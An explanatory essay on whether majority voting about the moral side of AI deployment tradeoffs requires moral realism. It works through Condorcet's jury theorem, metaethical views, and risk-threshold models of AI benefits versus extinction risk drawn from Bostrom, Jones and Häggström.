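# Does majority voting on the moral side of AI tradeoffs presuppose moral realism?

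## What does a jury theorem require of the question put to the vote?

A jury theorem is a mathematical result that relates the chance that a group's vote is correct to the size of the group and the reliability of its members. In the best-known version, if each member does slightly better than a coin toss, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the first such theorem in 1785, and political theorists have since used it to argue that democracies tend to decide well. It appeals to anyone who hopes to settle a hard public question by asking many people. One such question is how much risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is worth accepting to benefit people now alive.

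That question is at least partly moral, which raises a problem because a jury theorem applies only where votes can be correct. According to moral realism, some moral judgments are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. For a moral realist, then, a vote on a moral question can be correct in the same sense as a vote on whether the defendant fired the gun. But many philosophers reject moral realism, and it is not obvious what they can conclude from a lopsided vote.

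### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. A voter's competence is the probability that the voter chooses the correct option. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), state the theorem with two premises. The first is that all voters have the same competence, which exceeds one half. The second is that voters are independent, so learning that one voted correctly does not change the probability that another did. Given both premises, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1 as that number grows without limit. A further condition, often left implicit, is that voters are sincere, meaning that they vote for the option they believe is correct.

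If three voters each have competence p, the majority is correct when all three are correct, which has probability p³, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). At a competence of 0.55, these probabilities are about 0.166 and 0.408, so the majority is correct with probability 0.575, two and a half percentage points higher than for a single voter.

Larger groups gain much more, and the law of large numbers explains why. Independent voters with a competence of 0.55 behave like tosses of a coin weighted to land heads 55% of the time. As the number of tosses grows, the share of heads tends to get closer to 55%, and a correct majority needs only more than 50%. Among 101 voters, the expected number of correct votes is about 5 above the halfway mark, but the standard deviation is also about 5, so chance can easily erase the lead. Among 601 voters, the expected lead is about 30 and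 the standard deviation only about 12, because the lead grows in proportion to the number of voters while the standard deviation grows in proportion to its square root.

| Number of voters | Majority correct at competence 0.45 | At competence 0.51 | At competence 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 11 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 101 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
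| 601 | 0.007 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 10,001 | below 0.001 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

The column for 0.45 mirrors the column for 0.55. If voters do slightly worse than a coin, adding voters brings the majority closer to certain error, and a group of 601 chooses correctly less than once in a hundred votes. Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, calls jury theorems "two-edged" because a larger group amplifies whatever tendency its voters already have, good or bad.

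Real electorates break the independence premise. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but voters still read the same reports and think in the same concepts, so a source that misleads one of them will probably mislead others. This shared evidence is a harder problem than discussion. Hawthorne argues that voters may debate as much as they like, provided that each then votes on their own best judgment rather than following a faction. To deal with shared evidence, Dietrich and Spiekermann let competence vary with the evidence the whole group faces, so that it is above one half when the evidence is helpful and below one half when the evidence misleads. They assume only that competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups then still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off.

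Suppose that the shared evidence is helpful in eight cases out of ten, giving each voter a 0.6 chance of being right, and misleading in the other two, where that chance falls to 0.4. Each voter is then right 56% of the time on average. If we treated the votes as independent, Condorcet's original theorem would imply that a large enough majority is almost certainly right. But the majority's chance of being right can't rise above 0.8, because adding voters in the misleading cases only makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The claim that large majorities are almost certainly right is therefore too strong even for ordinary factual questions, before anyone extends it to moral ones.

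The theorem treats each ballot as a report of what the voter believes about the question. A voter who knows which option is correct but votes for the more profitable one violates this assumption. Even jurors who want only a correct verdict can violate it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a juror on a panel of nine believes the defendant is guilty. She notices that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four, infers that in that case four competent colleagues must have seen signs of innocence, and votes to acquit. If all nine reason this way, they unanimously acquit someone they all think is guilty. Her inference assumes that the others vote sincerely, so it fails if they reason as she does.

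### Correct by what standard?

Competence is the probability of voting for the correct option, so it is undefined unless something makes one option correct. In a criminal trial, whether the defendant committed the crime determines which verdict is correct, whatever the jurors decide. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the "main metaphysical assumption" behind these theorems.

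Political philosophers speak here of a procedure-independent standard, one that determines which option is correct regardless of the vote's outcome. Joshua Cohen made it the first element of his account of voting in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986), an early statement of the view that democracy has some of its authority because it tends to reach correct decisions. In a passage quoted in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg 2015), Cohen asks for a standard, based on justice or the common good, that is "independent of current consensus" and of the outcome of any vote. He adds that votes should express beliefs about what is correct by this standard, not personal preferences, and that voters should adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe.

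Cohen's phrase excludes both standards set by the vote itself and standards that rest on an existing consensus, but a jury theorem needs to exclude only the first. If the winning option is correct because it won, every majority is correct by definition, and the voters' competence makes no difference. Voters can be right or wrong about what their community already agrees on, so a jury theorem can use a standard based on that agreement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and Spiekermann ask for this weaker kind of independence, under which whatever makes an option correct must not depend on who or how many take part, on their deliberation, or on the rule for counting votes. They say explicitly that this does not require moral realism, and that moral facts constructed by a society would suffice if they were constructed before the decision.

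The premise that one option is correct can be taken apart into separate requirements on the question.

1. The question can have a true answer. Someone who says that vanilla beats chocolate may only be voicing a liking, and a liking is neither true nor false.
2. The question does have a true answer, and that answer favours exactly one of the options. "Does Mars or Venus have the stronger influence on your marriage?" has the form of a factual question. If neither planet has any influence, both answers on offer are false.
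3. Something other than the vote fixes the answer, and does so beforehand. A committee that votes on the name of a new bridge is not trying to find out what the bridge's name is.

Duncan Black, the economist who rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958, thought that elections do not meet these requirements, and he dismissed the idea that they have an independent standard of correctness. His view seems too sweeping, because a parliament voting on health spending, to take the encyclopedia's example, faces both empirical questions (what the money would achieve) and questions of value (what is worth achieving). We can see that the empirical questions have answers without a theory of morality.

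Sometimes a question lacks a clear answer simply because its wording is vague. In a presidential election, for example, it is unclear whether voters are supposed to say who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the same point about the 2016 British referendum on European Union membership. The ballot would have collected preferences if it had asked which outcome voters preferred, and beliefs if it had asked which was better for the United Kingdom. Instead it asked what the country "should" do, and whether there is a fact about that depends on how one reads the word and on one's view of morality. Better drafting can remove the vagueness, but it cannot settle whether a clearly worded moral question has a true answer.

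### Which views of morality meet the requirements?

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. Its first big division is between cognitivists, who think moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false, and non-cognitivists, who deny this. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, gives the classic example from A. J. Ayer, for whom "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. The main descendant of Ayer's view is expressivism, according to which moral judgments express attitudes such as approval or plans, and do not describe moral facts.

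Expressivism seems to make a moral ballot like a ballot on ice cream, since it counts attitudes and no attitude is the correct one. Some expressivists resist that conclusion. With his quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn tries to justify talk of moral truth and error on an expressivist basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes the aim of quasi-realism as explaining why people may treat moral judgments as apt for truth even though, strictly speaking, they are not true or false in any robust sense. The qualifier "robust" matters because there is also a thin, or deflationary, notion of truth, on which calling a judgment true adds little to making the judgment, and a quasi-realist can use that notion freely.

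Cognitivism alone does not guarantee the jury theorem a question that a majority can get right. Error theorists are cognitivists, since they agree that moral judgments aim at truth, but they hold that no judgment asserting a moral requirement or value is true. Joyce compares them with atheists, who can agree that "God loves you" is a claim about how things are and still think it untrue. A congregation might vote on which of two saints answers prayers faster, with each ballot recording a sincere belief about a factual matter. If no saint answers prayers, no majority can be right, however large it is and however carefully its members have thought. An error theorist takes the same view of a vote on which of two policies is morally better.

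The theorem requires some moral judgments to be true, and by one common definition that already amounts to moral realism, or very nearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) counts as realists those who think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of the claims are true. Only some accounts, it adds, also require those facts to be independent of human thought. Joyce calls realism without this requirement "minimal" and realism with it "robust", and he follows tradition in using "realism" alone for the robust kind. A dispute over whether majority voting on morals presupposes realism can therefore be partly about what the word means. Anyone who applies a jury theorem to a moral question is almost immediately committed to minimal realism. The more interesting dispute is about robust realism, which holds that moral truths are independent of what anyone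 thinks or feels about them.

Robust realism is a stronger assumption than the one stated in the theorem. Joyce's example of a fact that depends on people is the price of a diamond. If everyone came to think the diamond was worth less, it would be worth less, but it would still be made of carbon whatever everyone thought. A panel could vote on whether the diamond's market price this morning was above or below 1,000 dollars. The answer depends entirely on human attitudes, but the panel can still get it wrong, because those attitudes had fixed the price before the panel met. A jury theorem applies to this panel as well as it applies to a jury, but it would not apply if the panel were itself setting the price.

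Constructivism treats moral truth somewhat as Joyce treats the price. Constructivists hold that moral truths exist but that the attitudes, agreements or reasoning of actual or idealised people determine them. According to conventionalism, the correct moral answer for a community is the one that its culture's prevailing values and norms recommend. Moral majoritarianism doesn't require shared values. It holds that the correct decision for a community is the one that is correct from the point of view of most of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems notes that if the voters themselves make up the community, each added voter can change which option is correct. The standard stays the same only if membership in the community doesn't depend on who votes.

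Moral majoritarianism uses voter-specific truths, which are answers that are correct relative to one voter's values or ends. This is a form of relativism, the view that a moral claim is true only relative to some person or group. The opposite of relativism is absolutism, the view that moral truth is not relative in this way, and Joyce warns against the common mistake of taking realism to be the opposite. Someone could be both a relativist and a realist, holding that different duties bind different groups and that this is simply a fact about the universe. Relativism does threaten the theorem's assumption that one option is correct for everyone voting. If going ahead is correct relative to Ann's values and incorrect relative to Ben's, "the correct option" does not yet refer to anything.

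| View | Can a moral question have a true answer? | Does it have one? | Is the answer there before the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Yes | Some moral questions do | Yes |
| Constructivism | Yes | Yes, where the construction yields a verdict | Yes, unless the vote does the constructing |
| Conventionalism | Yes | Yes, where prevailing norms yield a verdict | Yes |
| Moral majoritarianism | Yes | One for each community | Yes, once its membership is settled |
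| Voter-specific truth | Yes | One for each voter, perhaps none in common | Yes |
| Expressivism | No | No | Does not arise |
| Quasi-realism | In a thin sense of "true" | In the same thin sense | In the same thin sense |
| Error theory | Yes | No | Does not arise |

Moral realism also does not guarantee that the conditions of a jury theorem are met. A realist holds that some moral judgments are true, but a particular moral question may still have no answer that favours one option over the other. Two policies might be equally good, or good in ways that cannot be ranked, and then neither side of the vote is correct. Nor does realism imply that voters are competent. As Joyce points out, facts that do not depend on human minds are the facts about which everyone can be mistaken. Whether voters do better than a coin toss at finding such facts, if there are any, is a separate question, and the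 0.45 column in the table of majorities shows how much the majority's accuracy depends on the answer.

### Being right and being entitled to decide

People who say that the majority should settle a matter may be making an epistemic claim, that the majority's choice is probably correct, or a procedural claim, that the choice has standing because of how it was made, whether or not it is correct. Jury theorems bear only on the epistemic claim, so they can't establish whether anyone has a right to take part or whether majority voting is fair.

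Either claim can hold without the other. Nine out of ten doctors may be right that a patient should have an operation, but she may still refuse it, because their agreement is evidence about her health and gives them no authority over her body. Conversely, a vote among flatmates on the colour of the hallway can bind them all even though no colour is correct. Theories of democracy often join the two claims. Fabienne Peter, in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, uses the name "standard account" for theories that centre on the power of democratic procedures to track a truth that exists independently of the actual decision process, and that make the legitimacy of decisions depend at least partly on that power. Such a theory, unlike a purely procedural one, requires the question to have a correct answer.

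The difference matters most to the people who lose the vote. In a passage of *The Social Contract* that Schwartzberg quotes, Jean-Jacques Rousseau tells the outvoted citizen that the result proves only that he was mistaken about the general will, which is roughly the common good as the people's own will. "Proves" is too strong, but Hawthorne shows how a majority can give the losing side a reason to change its mind. In the simplest case, the voters are independent and each has competence p whichever option is correct. Each vote for the winner then multiplies the odds that the winner is correct by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so only the margin matters. At a competence of 0.55, a result of 61 to 40 multiplies the odds by about 68. A doubter who began at ten to one against the winning option should end at nearly seven to one in its favour.

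Procedural grounds alone cannot justify demanding that the losing side change its mind. If the case for accepting the result is that everyone had an equal say, the 40 voters who lost can comply while still thinking that the 61 chose badly, and they can vote the same way next time. Their compliance does not require the question on the ballot to have a correct answer, but it does require some reason to respect a fair procedure, and that reason itself looks like a moral claim.

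## Which part of a choice between AI's benefits and extinction risk is moral?

Suppose voters must choose whether to deploy a powerful AI system now or hold it back. The system might cure diseases and make people much richer, but it might also cause human extinction. Voters may split because they disagree about how likely extinction is, which is a factual question even if nobody can answer it with confidence. They may also split because they value the possible outcomes differently. A short formula separates these two sources of disagreement.

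### The risk threshold

Let p be the probability that deployment ends in extinction, b the gain if it goes well, and L the loss if it ends in extinction, where holding the system back counts as zero. Deployment brings the gain with probability 1 − p and the loss with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p)b − pL. This exceeds zero when b is greater than p(b + L), or in other words when

p < b/(b + L).

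The fraction on the right is the risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a given set of values still favours going ahead. The threshold is 50% if the gain and the loss are equally large, and 10% if the loss is nine times the gain.

Ann and Ben both believe that p is 5%. Ann counts only people now alive. She expects a successful system to add 10 years to the average person's life, and extinction to take away the 40 years that person would otherwise have left. With b = 10 and L = 40, her threshold is 10/50, or 20%. Deployment gives each person an expected gain of 9.5 years and an expected loss of 2, so Ann votes to deploy.

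Ben accepts all of Ann's figures but also counts the people who would have lived later if humanity had survived. He thinks this makes the loss 100 times larger, or 4,000 years for each person now alive. His threshold is therefore 10/4,010, or about 0.25%. The expected loss is now 200 years and the expected gain is still 9.5 years, so Ben votes to hold the system back.

Ben leaves the gain at 10 because he expects later generations to get the benefits anyway, from a safer system built later. Ann can agree with this too, since it doesn't affect her sum. If holding back deprived all later generations of the benefits, Ben would have to raise b as well as L. If both were 100 times larger, his threshold would be 20% again. A large future lowers the threshold only if future people have much more to lose from extinction than to gain from deployment now.

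Ann and Ben agree on every fact and still vote differently. Further research on AI could lead them to vote the same way only if it changed the value of p they share. Both would vote to deploy if p fell below 0.25%, and both would vote to hold back if it rose above 20%. Their moral disagreement affects the vote only when p lies between their two thresholds.

### What the formula leaves out

If the risk is below the threshold, deploying now is better than never deploying, but deploying later might be better still. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), models this choice for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Like Ann, Bostrom counts only people now alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies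 a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Extinction would then take 40 years from the average person and success would add 1,360, so the threshold is about 97%.

That figure does not mean that people should accept a 97% risk if they can wait for a lower one. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and if it starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait. About 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, so waiting is worthwhile only while the fall in extinction risk makes up for those deaths. Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could itself do harm, for instance by moving development to less careful countries, and that his analysis does not imply any particular policy.

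The formula also leaves out attitudes to risk. Bostrom imagines a coin that doubles your remaining lifespan if it lands heads and kills you if it lands tails. The gain equals the loss, so the threshold is 50%, and tossing the coin and refusing come out equal. Under the formula, a small bonus for heads would make tossing the better choice, but Bostrom expects that few people would do it. They might value their later years less than their earlier ones, which we could include by lowering b. Or they might be unwilling to stake everything they have on even odds, which the formula doesn't include.

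The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are or whether anyone agreed to the risk. A voter who believes that people have a right not to have such risks forced on them may reject the formula altogether.

Before the facts about AI can tell voters how to vote, then, they need answers to several moral questions:

- How much are longer and richer lives worth to people now alive?
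- Do benefits count for less because they come later?
- Do people who may never exist count, and how much?
- May anyone impose a risk of death on people who have not consented to it?

The published models of AI's benefits and risks reach very different conclusions, largely because they answer these questions differently.

### How much are longer and richer lives worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. He starts from the value Americans place on their own lives. A typical estimate is about $250,000 for a year of life, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year.

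In Jones's simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, so a 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and using the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they value their lives more, and they should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the risk is 2% a year instead, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which outweighs the 10% gain, so they should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

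How long people should keep using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent by γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. With an extinction risk of 1% a year, the best choice in Jones's model is then to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the best choice in the model is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is about 4%.

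The difference is so large because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. In Jones's version with γ at 2, the average American already has six sevenths of the highest welfare that consumption could provide. Infinite wealth would raise that person's welfare by only one sixth, which is a small gain compared with losing everything.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at deployment, as on Ann and Ben's ballot. Deployment is optimal in this model when the risk is below 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare if AI succeeds. This is the same threshold as b/(b + L), because success adds b = U₁ − U₀ and extinction loses L = U₀. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives his thresholds for different benefits and values of γ.

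| What successful AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If the agreed risk of extinction is 5%, someone who expects AI only to speed up growth should vote to deploy it if γ is close to 1 and to hold back if γ is 3. They should also hold back if γ is 2, but only narrowly, because the highest risk worth accepting is then just under 5%. If they expect AI to halve mortality too, they should vote to deploy it at both 2 and 3, because the limit on how much consumption can add does not apply to extra years of life. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units".

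It is not obvious whether γ is a moral input. How quickly consumption loses its value to people is a factual matter, which economists can try to estimate from behaviour. But using such an estimate to decide how much extinction risk everyone should bear assumes that policy should follow the trade-offs people make in their own lives, which is a moral premise. Jones's choice of γ also rests partly on a moral judgment. When γ is 1 or less, his model implies that any risk short of certain annihilation is worth taking for infinite consumption. He finds this "unappealing" and counts it in favour of higher values of γ.

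Bostrom gets much higher thresholds than most of Jones's because he assumes a far larger gain in lifespan. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, his threshold would be 33%, and it would rise to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. These results depend on the extra years being worth having. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little, so someone who holds it would value success much less and want to wait longer. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is evidence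 that old people value their remaining months highly even when they are ill. Bostrom's largest figures, however, depend on people living for many centuries, and the study provides little evidence about whether a person's nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as their fortieth.

The gains would also be unequal. Jones and Bostrom both point out that poor people have more to gain from the gamble and less to lose, and Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have less time to wait. A healthy 25-year-old and a dying 80-year-old may therefore want different launch dates without disagreeing about morality, since each may be right about their own interests. The moral question is how much each person's interests should count. According to prioritarianism, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, and Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch.

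### Do later benefits count for less?

A pure discount rate gives less weight to a benefit because it comes later. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model lies centuries away, so discounting greatly reduces it. By his formula, a 3% rate makes 1,400 years of life expectancy worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years worth about 18. The threshold falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk of extinction were 50% and could never be reduced, Bostrom's model would favour launching at once if benefits were not discounted, but never launching at a 3% rate. Ann and Ben's 5% risk is below both thresholds, so Bostrom's discount rate would not change the vote in their case.

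Jones counts future generations at a discount, and giving them more weight can lower or raise the threshold, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. In his main case, the discount rate is one percentage point above the birth rate, and he also tests a rate 0.45 points below it. With infinite consumption, no change in mortality and γ at 2, this reduces the threshold from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halves mortality, the threshold rises from 30.4% to 91.2%.

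Caring more about the future seems, paradoxically, to make people more willing to risk losing it, because future generations in Jones's example would also live longer. In an even simpler example, Jones supposes that the same number of people are born every year forever and that AI doubles their lifespans. This doubles the total amount of life, so someone who adds up welfare without discounting would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to achieve it.

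Ben reached the opposite conclusion because he expected later generations to get the benefits even if voters held the system back. Jones's model compares using AI with never using it, so every future generation loses the longer lives if society decides against AI. Whether delay would deprive future people of those benefits is a factual question, and the answer can matter as much as the discount rate. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to include growth that does not come from AI and pauses for safety work. Growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk because it makes holding back more attractive. Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice for some parameter values.

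### Do people who may never exist count?

Bostrom's timing paper takes what he calls a "person-affecting" approach, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Much of his earlier work takes an approach he calls impersonal, which also counts everyone who might come to exist. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction. He did not need to change his mind about the dangers of AI to write the later paper, because the two arguments differ mainly on the moral question of whose interests count.

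Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter objected that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance. At a risk of 5%, this is nearly true. If we count only people with an average of 40 years left and value every year equally, deployment is the better choice if success would add more than 2.1 years to their lives. Almost any serious medical breakthrough would do that, so it hardly matters whether Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is realistic. At higher risks, the size of the gain matters more. Bostrom replied in the discussion that he does not endorse the person-affecting approach as the correct view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out the implications of each part separately.

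Ben's vote does not depend on exactly how much weight he gives to future people either. At a risk of 5% and with a gain of 10 years, holding back is the better choice once the loss exceeds 190 years per living person. That is less than five times Ann's figure, so Ben would vote the same way if he had multiplied the loss by five instead of 100. Two voters can therefore disagree greatly about how much future people matter and still vote the same way.

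Another objection is that people now alive care about what happens after they die. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who himself cares about future generations, complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's analysis omits this. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but suggests that it may roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake. This reply covers only concern for people who are already alive, not the desire for humanity to continue after they have all died.

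Such concerns would have to be strong to change Ann's vote. If living people valued humanity's survival as highly as 150 extra years of their own lives, the total loss would reach 190 years and the threshold would fall to 5%. Some commenters on LessWrong thought people care a lot about humanity's future, while another pointed to falling birth rates as evidence that they do not. Opinion polls might help to answer the factual question of how much people care, but it is a moral question whether a voter should count those wishes or only the effects on people's own lives.

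Ann and Ben also disagree about whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view could justify lower thresholds. Ann counts only the years that living people would lose, so she has no reason to distinguish the two cases. Ben does, because if a tenth of the population dies, the survivors can still have descendants.

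This dispute matters less when people are voting on how much to spend on safety measures. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national income a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces it. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight, and including them can make the amount much larger. Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a newsletter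 summary of Jones's results, gives 5.9% and 8.3% of national income for two scenarios that ignore future generations and 29.5% for one that includes them.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, make a related argument about catastrophes in general. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on one prominent longtermist argument, because it would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices even just to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on prevention. Ann and Ben could therefore both vote yes on a ballot about safety funding.

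They still disagree about deployment. Funding safety research gives Ann more protection at a price she is willing to pay, whereas holding the system back would deny her the extra years she hopes for. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more. Wanting to stay alive does not make someone cautious about AI if they also hope that AI will keep them alive.

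### May anyone impose the risk without consent?

Häggström (2025) begins *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a hypothetical taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest family members when a drawbridge starts to rise. If the driver offered to jump the gap, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, you would obviously refuse.

The risk threshold leads to the same conclusion. For someone with 40 years left to live, saving five minutes justifies at most about a one in four million risk of death. The driver's offer is therefore a terrible gamble, and we can explain why it should be refused without mentioning consent. To find out whether consent matters in its own right, we need a case where the odds are good. Suppose a surgeon can offer a patient the same gamble as Ann's, with a 5% chance of dying and losing 40 years of life, and a 95% chance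 of gaining ten years. The expected gain is much larger than the expected loss, but operating would still be wrong if the patient refused.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The comparison is useful for thinking about the odds, since everyone now alive will die without some such breakthrough, but less so for thinking about consent. A patient accepts a risk to her own life, while deployment would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. A voter who thinks refusals are decisive has a threshold of zero, whatever the values of b and L.

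Häggström says that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he asks instead for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. But a majority cannot consent for the minority the way a patient consents to her own operation. If the vote makes it permissible to expose the minority to the risk, it must do so for another reason, such as the fairness of the procedure. Häggström's proposal is therefore closer to a procedural claim than to an epistemic one.

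Holding the system back also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have accepted a large risk for the chance of a cure. Someone who objects to imposing deployment on people, but not to imposing delay, needs a further moral premise, such as that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them. Many people accept that premise, but no value of p could establish it.

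A vote on whether to deploy combines these moral judgments with judgments about the facts. Suppose every voter knows that p is 5%. If 60% of voters share Ann's values and 40% share Ben's, deployment will win a large vote by about 60 to 40. If Ben's weighting is correct, a randomly chosen voter has only a 0.4 probability of choosing the correct option, even though everyone has the facts right. That probability is the voter's competence, and it is undefined if nothing makes either option correct.

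## If there are moral facts, is a majority likely to find them?

Suppose moral realism is true and there is a fact about how much weight future people deserve. The 60% of voters who share Ann's values may still be wrong about it. A realist who wants to learn something from their vote therefore also needs a reason to think that voters are good at finding moral facts.

### Do voters beat a coin toss?

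Goodin and Spiekermann (2018), in *An epistemic theory of democracy*, argue that doing better than chance is a modest requirement for voters. A voter with no information and no leanings would vote at random and be right half the time. Anyone who takes an interest in the issue or picks up relevant information should do slightly better. "It is hard to see how people, in general, would be worse than random," they write. They also count a choice as correct if it is the best option on the ballot, even if a better policy is possible.

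This would be a good argument if ignorance were the only obstacle, because ignorance alone can't make a voter do worse than a coin flip, but prejudice can. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that people have more or less systematic views, and that a person with a bad system could be wrong all the time. Estlund would not be surprised if voters in a society with systematic racism or sexism did worse than a coin flip on matters involving race or sex. Gaus (1997), in *Does democracy reveal the voice of the people?*, also objected to the assumption that voters are competent.

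Goodin and Spiekermann accept that prejudice lowers competence, but they hope that giving every adult a vote makes the electorate more diverse and so weakens the effect of any one prejudice. This is plausible when voters' prejudices favour different sides, but less so when nearly everyone shares the same prejudice. Every voter in a ballot on AI is alive now, so a bias towards people now alive could affect all of them. Ann would deny that her concern for living people is a bias, and she might say that Ben is too impressed by a very large number. We can't say which of them is prejudiced without first deciding how much future people matter.

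Estlund also doubts that a majority is reliable when each voter is barely better than random. A thousand voters who are each 50.00000001% likely to be right are, as a group, practically no more reliable than a coin flip. He says that if each were 51% likely to be right, the majority would almost certainly be right, but it would actually be right only about 73% of the time.

In a national referendum, a much smaller edge would be enough. If ten million people voted independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time with a competence of 50.04%, and wrong more than 99% of the time with a competence of 49.96%. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point can therefore reverse the result, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could estimate people's moral competence that precisely.

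Estlund thinks public discussion can make democratic decisions better than random ones. He also warns against inferring too much from voters' poor results in political quizzes, since parents also do badly in surveys about raising healthy and educated children. But he objects that a jury theorem cannot establish the premise that voters are competent.

### Can the vote itself show that voters are competent?

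Goodin and Estlund suggest inferring voters' average competence from the result. If 60% of a large electorate choose one option, average competence is either 0.60 or 0.40, depending on whether that option is correct. The result alone doesn't determine which number is right. Williams (2025) recounts in *Does this democracy work?* that they choose the higher one on a principle of charity, which presumes that people are competent until there is evidence that they are not.

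They also look for signs that something else has gone wrong. If 98% of voters agree, their average competence would have to be 0.98 or 0.02. Neither is believable, so it is more likely that many voters followed one another. If white voters mostly chose one option and black voters the other, the votes probably reflected each group's interests rather than anyone's view of what was right. Williams thinks these checks are useful but too imprecise to show whether such problems changed the outcome. He also rejects the principle of charity, because nobody would presume that laypeople are competent in mechanical engineering.

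How strongly a vote supports the winning option depends almost entirely on the presumption that voters are competent. As calculated earlier, a vote of 61 to 40 multiplies the odds that the winning option is right by about 68 if each voter has a competence of 0.55. But if we think it equally likely that all the voters have a competence of 0.55 or that they all have one of 0.45, the same result doesn't change the odds, because competent voters are as likely to give the right option a 21-vote lead as incompetent voters are to give the wrong option one.

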